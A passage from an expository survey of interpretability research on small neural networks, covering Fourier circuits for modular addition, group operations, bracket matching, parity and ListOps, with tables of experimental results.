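3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).
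4. The network adds these values over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only if c is the right answer. Step 3 is a weighted sum, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers stored in the weights. Step 2 is the hard step because the network has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b.

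Modulo 5, one circle is enough. For 4+3 with k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. Modulo 113, a single circle is too crowded. Take 100+50, which leaves 37. On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 sits at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°, and the sum of 210.3° is indeed the position of 37. But 45 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and if all five count equally, the scores are these:

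| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 21 and 53 score highest. They are equally far from the correct answer, 37, on opposite sides, and both score 2.4 below it. With only one circle, the correct answer leads by 0.0015. A network could widen that lead with larger weights, but it would have to scale up its scores more than 1,500 times to reach 2.4, and weight decay works against large weights.

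### Four lines of evidence

The first evidence for this account comes from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. There are 56 possible frequencies modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues found that only six had more than negligible strength in the input vectors, and that later parts of the network used five of those six. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell periodically as a and b changed.

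Periodic weights could be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also traced the computation itself. The output scores depend almost entirely on ten combinations of the neurons' values, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in these combinations. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

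Individual neurons showed the same pattern. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which involve removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the damage. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Erasing the ten combinations from the neurons raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

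The account is incomplete, since no single-frequency formula fits 79 of the neurons that well. But removing the unexplained remainder did not hurt the network's performance, which suggests that the remainder wasn't useful.

The circuit also appears in networks other than transformers. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network on the same task and found six frequencies. Accuracy stayed above 99% with any one of them removed, but fell to 28% with four removed and to chance with all six removed. The frequencies are evidently partly redundant, as the table above suggests. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar product terms in an image-generating network that receives pictures of a and b and has to draw their sum.

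### The circuit forms before the score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two progress measures to track how much the network relied on them at each stage of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training entries when only those five are removed. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only slightly in a network that has only memorised.

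| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets its training entries right but gradually changes how it computes them. Test accuracy jumps later, when weight decay removes the memorised solution, so the sudden jump is the end of a slow process.

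Nobody can compute these measures until training is over, because they use the frequencies of the finished network. This makes them weak forecasting tools, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) instead measures the share of the variation in the hidden units that depends only on a+b, which does not require a list of frequencies.

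The frequencies a network ends up with seem to be settled early. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks without attention, mostly modulo 23. They prove, for a simplified version, that within each neuron the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned with the output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. Different random seeds therefore produce different sets of frequencies.

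### Clocks and pizzas

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero, so it cannot directly multiply two inputs. Attention can multiply because it scales one vector by a weight computed from others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore compared a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention weights, both trained to add modulo 59. Both networks learned the task. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network used the method described above, which they named the Clock, and that the constant-attention network used a different one, the Pizza.

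The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on a+b. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score times a factor that shrinks as the two points move apart. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so this circle cannot tell the two cases apart. The network needs other circles, on which those pairs are not opposite.

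This weakness makes the proposal testable. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one circle, its overall accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the ordinary network got every answer right and the constant-attention network got 91.4% right. The Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

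Zhong and colleagues then varied the share of ordinary attention between the two extremes. As the share increased, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

He and colleagues explain how neurons that only add and bend can get the product they need. In their networks, each neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is an offset particular to that neuron, and its output weights follow cos(wc+2φ). The doubled offset makes sense if squaring takes the place of ReLU, as it does in their theory. The square of the input contains the term

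2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b)),

and the first part is the wanted angle with an offset of 2φ, which the output weights cancel. Each neuron also produces unwanted terms. But the offsets of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so most of these terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If one works the average through, what remains is cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Pizza score with the factor squared.

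Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock and Pizza methods do not really differ. Using the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, they grouped all the neurons of one frequency and examined their values before ReLU. In both the Pizza network and the Clock network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, whereas a Clock should have produced a circle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been the distinguishing feature of the Pizza.

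This is good evidence that the two networks share their first stage, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock network's score for the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b than the other network's did. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail an algorithm's description should include.

Many networks also fit neither name. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had input vectors that passed a strict test for circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis.

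### Matrices or cosets?

The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and the method of rotations generalises to other groups. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, whose entries are the cosines and sines in the circuit of Nanda and colleagues. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use representations for every finite group. On this account, a network looks up the matrices of a and b and multiplies them. To score each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix of the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is correct. For rotations it equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier circuit is a special case.

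Chughtai and colleagues mainly tested networks on the group of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, where the order in which two rearrangements are combined can change the result. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%. The representations a network learned varied with the random seed. They concluded that networks share a family of methods but that the particular circuits are arbitrary.

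In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and group but reached a different conclusion. They explain the network in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. One example is the set of all 24 rearrangements that put a given object in a given position. A neuron adds one number for the left input and one for the right, and the two cancel exactly when the product belongs to the neuron's coset. In this example, a nonzero sum means that the object is not in that position. The 25 combinations of object and position provide enough of these signals to identify any of the 120 products.

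Across 228 networks, 128 trained on five objects and 100 on six, over 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of these neurons were almost exactly constant within each coset. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the method relies on cancelling. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes each neuron a better detector of "not zero", reduced the loss. There would be no reason to expect this if the networks were multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the simplest case (whether a rearrangement is even or odd), and they showed that counting shared cosets would also produce the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had reported.

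Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe single neurons correctly but don't fully explain how the neurons work together. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron is tied to a pair of these vectors. This structure explains why the neurons fit both descriptions, and why the networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common one shuffles five vectors and needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer one shuffles ten and needs at least 100.

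Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights without trying every input. If an explanation misses something important, the guarantee comes out low. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the one based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them. A failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, since a better proof might succeed. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got similar results, so those interventions are weaker evidence for the coset method than they first appear. Wu and colleagues say that they also lack a full explanation for about half of the networks.

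### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim, that all these circuits are versions of one algorithm, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They base the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. For instance, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number lies in both cosets.

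A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors that would allow a network to split the numbers into exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. In the example above, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45 on the circle with k = 14, and 79 and 108 on the circle with k = 35. No other number is close to 37 on all five circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

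Their experiments cover networks with and without attention, from one to four layers deep, with both prime and composite moduli. In a large share of these settings, they could replace every first-layer neuron with a single wave in *a* plus a single wave in *b* without losing accuracy. Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves because they measured the neurons after ReLU, which creates such products when applied to a sum of waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which is composite, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

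These results support a common template for modular addition. This claim is easier to satisfy than the earlier ones because it leaves out the details on which Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues also report an exception they cannot explain. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus, instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the template extends to other groups, based on the work of Stander and colleagues with rearrangements, but they did not test any groups in between.

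### Multiplication in the wrong order

While researchers were debating how networks add, networks seemed to multiply by a different method that was much harder to interpret. Furuta and others (2024) reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, and Doshi and others (2024) derived solutions that did the same.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the disorder came from the order in which the numbers were listed. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used on 30% of the products, leaving out zero, and then listed the numbers by exponent (1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on) before looking for waves.

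| Measure | Numbers in ordinary order | Numbers ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the frequencies (0 = even, 1 = a single one) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Three of them divide 112, so they sort the exponents into exact cosets, much as McCracken and colleagues saw modulo 66. Frequency 56 shows only whether the exponent is odd or even. Nguyen found sparse patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113. Modulo 113, they appeared in about 80% of seeds. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence is less complete than for addition.

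The result is unsurprising in hindsight, because relabelling the numbers makes no difference to the network. The earlier finding of "all frequencies" was correct for the ordinary order of the numbers, but it was a mistake to read it as a fact about the algorithm. An analyst who calls a network uninterpretable may only have looked at it in unsuitable coordinates.

Researchers can also see structure that isn't there, because anyone who tries enough orderings will eventually find one in which noise looks regular. Nguyen avoided this by taking the ordering from the algebra of the task. No such algebra is known for most of what large networks do, so failing to find structure there is only weak evidence that none exists.

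### What a decoded circuit adds to a test score

An experimenter can measure a network's accuracy on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 in moments, without knowing its circuit. The circuit explains that accuracy and can be used to predict what will break it. Zhong and colleagues used the Pizza formula to predict which pairs the network would get wrong when only one circle was left. The progress measures showed that a network was changing its method during thousands of passes in which its test score hardly moved. An explanation can also replace some of the testing. Wu and colleagues computed their guarantees in about a third of the time needed to try every input, and the difference in time grows with the size of the group. A proof of this kind would be much more useful when there are too many inputs to try one by one, as with long expressions, but so far it has worked only on very small networks.

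The circuit only adds two numbers, and only modulo 113. Its angles are multiples of 1/113 of a turn, so a full turn always removes 113. Given 30 and 40, it outputs 70, and the network would have to learn new input vectors and output weights to give 11, the answer modulo 59. Rotation is promising for longer sums because angles can be added any number of times, but the transformer has only one layer in which to add them before it computes the scores for the answer. Rangamani's recurrent network could have applied its update to a third number, but it never received one.

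## Matching brackets and counting modulo 2, each tested alone

To evaluate a bracketed expression modulo 5, a network has to match the brackets and keep updating a remainder until the input ends. An addition table tests neither ability. Researchers have tested bracket matching on Dyck languages, which contain brackets but no arithmetic, and remainder updating on parity, which is addition modulo 2 without brackets. Most of this work uses transformers, which do much better on brackets than on parity.

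### From a counter to a stack

With only one kind of bracket, a counter is enough to check matching. It goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one, and the string is correctly matched if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, but it is not correctly matched because the count is −1 after the third symbol.

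Counting is not enough when there are two kinds of bracket. Two separate counters would accept ([)] because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones, even though the round bracket closes while the square one is still open. The most recently opened bracket must close first, so a machine has to store the kinds of all the open brackets in order, as a stack does. At depth 10, a counter holds only the number 10, while a stack can hold any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of the two kinds.

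As with bracketed expressions, a limit on depth makes both languages finite-state. One kind of bracket with a depth of at most D needs D + 2 states, one for each possible number of open brackets and one for strings that are already invalid. With k kinds, the number of possible stacks is 1 + k + k² + … + k^D. For eight kinds and a depth of 10, that is about 1.2 billion states.

### Why experimenters ask for the legal next symbols

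The obvious test is to have a network classify strings as matched or unmatched, but it is hard to choose unmatched strings that rule out shortcuts. Suppose an experimenter mixes matched strings of 20 brackets of one kind with an equal number of random unmatched strings of the same length. About 84% of the unmatched strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can score about 92% just by comparing the two totals. Adding unmatched strings with equal totals defeats this shortcut, but the network may still use others that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

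Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, avoid the problem by giving the network only correct strings. After each symbol, the network must predict every symbol that could legally come next. For example, if there is no depth limit, ([ can be followed by (, [ or ], but not by ) or the end of the string. A network that gets every set right could also classify any string, because a string belongs to the language exactly when each of its symbols, including the end of the string, is legal where it appears.

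Altabaa and colleagues took this format from *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021), but they score it more strictly. Yao and colleagues reported accuracy on closing brackets, while Altabaa and colleagues count a string as correct only if the network is right at every position. A network that was right at 99.9% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 60% of 512-bracket strings entirely right.

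### What attention can compute

The first proofs showed limits on what attention can compute. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) began with hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. For any such network, one can fix a small share of the input symbols so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. On parity, flipping one of the ignored bits changes the right answer but not the output. The same argument shows that these networks cannot recognize Dyck languages of unlimited depth, even with a single kind of bracket.

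Hahn proved a weaker result for ordinary attention, which averages over all n positions. Changing one symbol moves the final vector by an amount of order 1/n, so on long inputs the network can't give confidently different answers to two strings that differ in one bit. A recurrent network that carries the parity along in its state does not have this problem. The result limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a correct answer can have a tiny margin. The proof assumes that each layer responds smoothly to its input. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can break that assumption by magnifying tiny differences. Chiang and Cholak used it in 2022 to show that a transformer can compute parity in principle.

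Limiting the nesting depth to D removes the obstacle for brackets. Yao and colleagues give two constructions, the first of which uses hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on either side, and adjacent matching pairs cancel out. In (()[]), the two inner pairs cancel in the first layer and the outer pair in the second. The last layer checks that no brackets are left.

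The second construction needs only two layers, whatever the depth limit. The first layer works out the depth at every position by averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth, which is the next one that has to close. Trained networks seem to do something similar. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang found that second-layer attention often picks out the correct earlier bracket.

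Yao and colleagues also tested whether training finds such solutions. They used strings with eight kinds of bracket and a depth limit of 10, with up to 700 symbols in training and 701 to 1,400 in testing. All their networks with two or more layers were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, only those that encoded position i as the single number i/6000 stayed nearly perfect, while those with either of the two standard positional encodings failed. In 16 languages with 2 to 128 kinds of bracket and depth limits from 3 to 15, two-layer transformers with the i/6000 encoding scored above 94% on longer strings. LSTMs fell below 80% on three of the largest languages when both types of network had at most 50 units of memory per layer. The test strings obeyed the same depth limit as the training strings, so these experiments tested generalisation to greater length but not to deeper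 nesting.

### Counting programs

For one kind of bracket without a depth limit, averaging is a natural way to keep the count. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out the method in detail. Each opening bracket enters the network as +1 and each closing one as −1. At every position, the first layer averages everything read so far, which gives the count divided by the number of symbols. The division leaves the sign unchanged. The network then turns each negative average into a positive error and sets everything else to zero, and the second layer averages the errors. For)(() this gives:

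| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error so far | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/18 |

The final count is 0, as it should be, but the average error is 1/18, so the string is wrong. In a string of n symbols, the error can be as small as about 1/n², so longer strings require finer precision.

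In 2024, Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, a programming language based on this kind of counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition and compare such counts. To check that brackets of one kind match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets and marks every position at which there have been more closing than opening ones. It accepts the string if no position is marked and the final totals are equal. Any C-RASP program can be compiled into a transformer, so writing one for a task proves that some transformer can do the task.

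C-RASP cannot express parity. It can test whether a string has more ones than zeros, but it has no operation that reduces a count modulo 2, and its other operations cannot be combined to do this. It also cannot check whether two kinds of bracket match at unlimited depth, because counts do not record the order in which the brackets opened. Altabaa and colleagues prove that it can do so when the depth is limited.

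Researchers also use the language to predict which tasks allow length generalisation. Huang and others (2025) studied an idealised learner that always chooses the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. They proved that this learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks that suitable versions of C-RASP can express. Real training does not necessarily choose the simplest solution, so a trained network may behave differently.

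### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. For 19 tasks, they worked out whether each theory predicts "easy" or "hard", then trained transformers to test the predictions. The tasks included parity, four versions of bracket matching, binary addition, looking up items in a list and finding paths in a graph.

| Theory | How it describes a transformer or its limits | Parity | One kind of bracket, any depth | Two kinds, any depth | Correct at trained size | Correct on longer inputs |
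|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads one position, and modular counting is impossible | hard | hard | hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits with "and", "or" and "not" gates | hard | hard | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count and compare | hard | easy | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
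| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Machines with small memories exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | Only a fixed amount of information passes from the start of the input to the rest | easy | hard | hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Training is hard if the number of bits that can flip the answer grows in proportion to length | hard | – | – | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

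If nesting depth is limited, every theory that applies to brackets predicts that matching them is easy. Parity is easy under BAPO because one bit is enough to summarise the first part of the string, whereas the number of open brackets has no upper limit unless depth is restricted.

C-RASP has the best record of the theories that cover all 19 tasks, but the totals favour theories that often predict "hard". Eleven of the 19 tasks were hard at the trained size, so predicting "hard" every time would have scored 11, more than either TC0 or MPC. On longer inputs, the same strategy would have scored 10 of 16, as many as the star-free theory. C-RASP also wrongly predicts that transformers will struggle to find the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and report what followed it, because C-RASP has no way to direct attention to particular content. Transformers learned this task, and some generalised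 to longer inputs.

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples. In the second, they trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They ran each of the 27 combinations of three network sizes and nine positional encodings with five seeds. In both experiments, a task counted as solved if at least one run reached 90% (adjusted for guessing on tasks with a single answer). For brackets, size means the number of pairs, so size 256 is a string of 512 brackets.

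| Task | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, depth at most 4 | solved at every size | failed |
| Two kinds, depth at most 4 | solved at every size | failed |
| One kind, any depth | solved up to 64 | solved by one run |
| Two kinds, any depth | solved up to 64 | failed |
| Parity | failed | failed |

Only one of 135 runs generalised to 256 pairs without a depth limit. It used a medium-sized network with no positional encoding, only a token marking the start of the string. This fits the counting method, which doesn't need positions. The run is evidence that training can find a solution that works at eight times the training size, but with these settings it rarely does. In the first experiment, the networks that failed on this task at 128 pairs or more got only 20 to 33% of strings right. Always answering as if the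 depth returned to zero only at the end would score about 25%.

The counting method may explain why the depth limit made the task easier to learn but harder to extend to longer strings. Without a limit, the network only has to distinguish a depth of 0 from anything higher, and an average of 0 means depth 0 at every position. With a limit of 4, it must also recognise when the depth is exactly 4, because no further bracket may open there. An average of 0.04 means depth 4 after 100 symbols but depth 8 after 200. The network therefore has to combine the average with the position, and longer strings include positions that did not occur in training.

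The poor results with a depth limit also seem to contradict those of Yao and colleagues, but Yao and colleagues trained on strings of up to 700 symbols and tested on strings up to twice that length, while Altabaa and colleagues trained on at most 64 brackets and tested on up to eight times as many. The i/6000 encoding was also not among the nine that Altabaa and colleagues tried, and their scoring was stricter.

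Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols, again with eight kinds of bracket and a depth limit of 10. On longer strings, networks that normalised their vectors after attention predicted the probabilities of the next symbol better than those that normalised only before it. Their explanation is that averaging over more symbols shrinks the signal from each one, and normalising afterwards restores its size.

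Altabaa and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and four other language models, giving them a written description of each task and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, none of the models solved parity or any of the bracket tasks at size 128. GPT-5 solved most tasks at that size, including parity, when allowed a medium amount of reasoning. It still failed on brackets, but Altabaa and colleagues suspect the answer format caused this, since for a string of 128 pairs the model must list 257 sets of legal symbols without a mistake. They used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so newer models may do better.

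### Cannot express, or does not learn

In Altabaa and colleagues' parity experiment, the networks unexpectedly got only 49.7 to 59.1% of their training examples right, where guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each of them about 256 times. A network with about three million weights can easily store 256 answers, so training failed to find a solution that the network could express.

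C-RASP, AC0 and the star-free theory all predicted that parity would be hard, but for a different reason, which is that no single network of the kind they describe can compute it at every length. That would explain a failure on long inputs but not on eight bits. Another task in the study also shows that networks can fail to learn something they are able to express. Networks trained only on the final answer did not learn to determine whether a particular edge appears in a list. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave the network a correct answer for every edge, it learned the task at nearly every size.

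*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why transformers have trouble learning parity. The explanation uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped. For "What is the first bit?", it is 1. For "Are there more ones than zeros?", it is about 8 in strings of 101 bits, since flipping one bit matters only when the counts are close. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n for strings of n bits.

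In a transformer, each bit of a long input has only a small influence, because attention averages over all positions. For the answer to depend on every bit, the network has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation. This also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove this for networks that are wide enough for their depth. If the two answers are +1 and −1 and all the weights change by a tiny random amount, then on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by n. For parity this bound is 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For the other two questions the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

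Training is likely to miss the weight settings that solve parity, because they are isolated and the loss is low only in a small region around each one. Even a network whose weights are very close to a solution will fail on long enough inputs, which would explain why length generalisation is so hard for parity.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) refers to earlier work in which transformers learned a shortcut for parity, memorising which counts of ones are odd. If attention supplies the fraction of ones in the string, the next step must convert that fraction to "odd" or "even" with a function that alternates between high and low values, more steeply the longer the string is. A function that fits one length also gives wrong answers at another, because a fraction of 3/8 means three ones out of eight, which is odd, but six out of 16, which is even.

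Hahn and Rofin tested their account on transformers, each trained on inputs of a single length from 4 to 30. They measured the sharpness of each solution by how much damage small random changes to the weights caused. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and rose little for three less sensitive functions. When they trained networks on parity at length 25, sharpness increased abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. Networks trained on only part of the table of a random function of ten bits filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the true one, so the preference for less sensitive functions also affects held-out tests.

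Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even at lengths around 300 when networks worked this way. This fits GPT-5's success on parity with reasoning switched on.

Their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the route that training takes through it. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and it is most informative about very long inputs, whereas Altabaa and colleagues used eight-bit inputs and networks that could attend only to earlier positions. They consider sensitivity the closest of the seven theories to the real cause, but their result does not confirm it directly.

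Results also depend on how long researchers train and how many runs they try. Hahn and Rofin got transformers to learn parity in 39 runs at length 25, but they discarded the runs that failed. In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained each run for 2,048 steps, far fewer than the 100,000 that were usual in the original grokking experiments. Brackets may also require long training, since Murty and others (2023) reported grokking of hierarchical structure in ordinary transformers. A finding that transformers do not learn a task therefore applies only to the training procedure used, whereas a proof that no transformer can express the task applies to every procedure.

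### Reading the depth inside a network

Test scores do not show how a network matches brackets, and looking inside it can also mislead. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers with two layers and one attention head on 20 kinds of bracket with a depth limit of 10. The networks chose the right closing bracket for distant pairs in at least 98% of cases. The researchers then used probes (another name for diagnostic classifiers) on the networks' internal vectors. The probes could recover the current depth fairly well early in training, but this does not establish that the networks use depth to match brackets.

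To check this, Sharma and colleagues removed the part of the vectors from which the probe read the depth. In harder versions of the task, with up to 40 kinds of bracket and depths up to 18, accuracy did not fall, even though the depth the probe recovered had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. They then blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random connection. In the networks trained on the original task, about 98% or more of the second layer's attention went to the matching opening bracket.

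The networks do use depth. When Sharma and colleagues altered the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that depth information helps direct it. This matches the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, in which the network uses depth to find the right bracket and then needs only that bracket. Wen and others (2023) had already warned, also using bounded Dyck languages, that examining parts of a transformer in isolation can give a misleading picture of how it works.

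The matching task may favour this result because each answer depends on a single earlier bracket. Sharma and colleagues also saw the same result in a simple grammar task, where the verb had to agree with one noun, but they expect it could be weaker when a network has to combine several quantities. Evaluating a nested expression is such a task, because the network must find the matching bracket and then compute what is inside.

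## ListOps: nested lists tested at greater depths

ListOps tests bracket matching and calculation together. Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed the task to find out whether networks can discover the structure of an input without being shown it.

A list consists of an opening bracket, an operator, its arguments and a closing bracket. Each argument is a digit or another list, and an operator takes at most five of them in the grammar set out in *Generalising Recursive Neural Models by Tensor Decomposition* (2020). MAX and MIN return the largest and smallest argument, MED returns the median (rounded down if it falls between two digits), and SM returns the sum modulo 10. The answer is always a single digit. The following example has a nesting depth of 3:

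`[SM 6 [MAX 2 [MIN 8 7 ] 4 ] 9 [MED 3 5 1 ] ]`

1. The innermost list, MIN of 8 and 7, gives 7.
2. MAX of 2, 7 and 4 gives 7.
3. MED of 3, 5 and 1 gives 3.
4. The outer sum is 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 = 25, which leaves 5.

### Networks that choose their own trees

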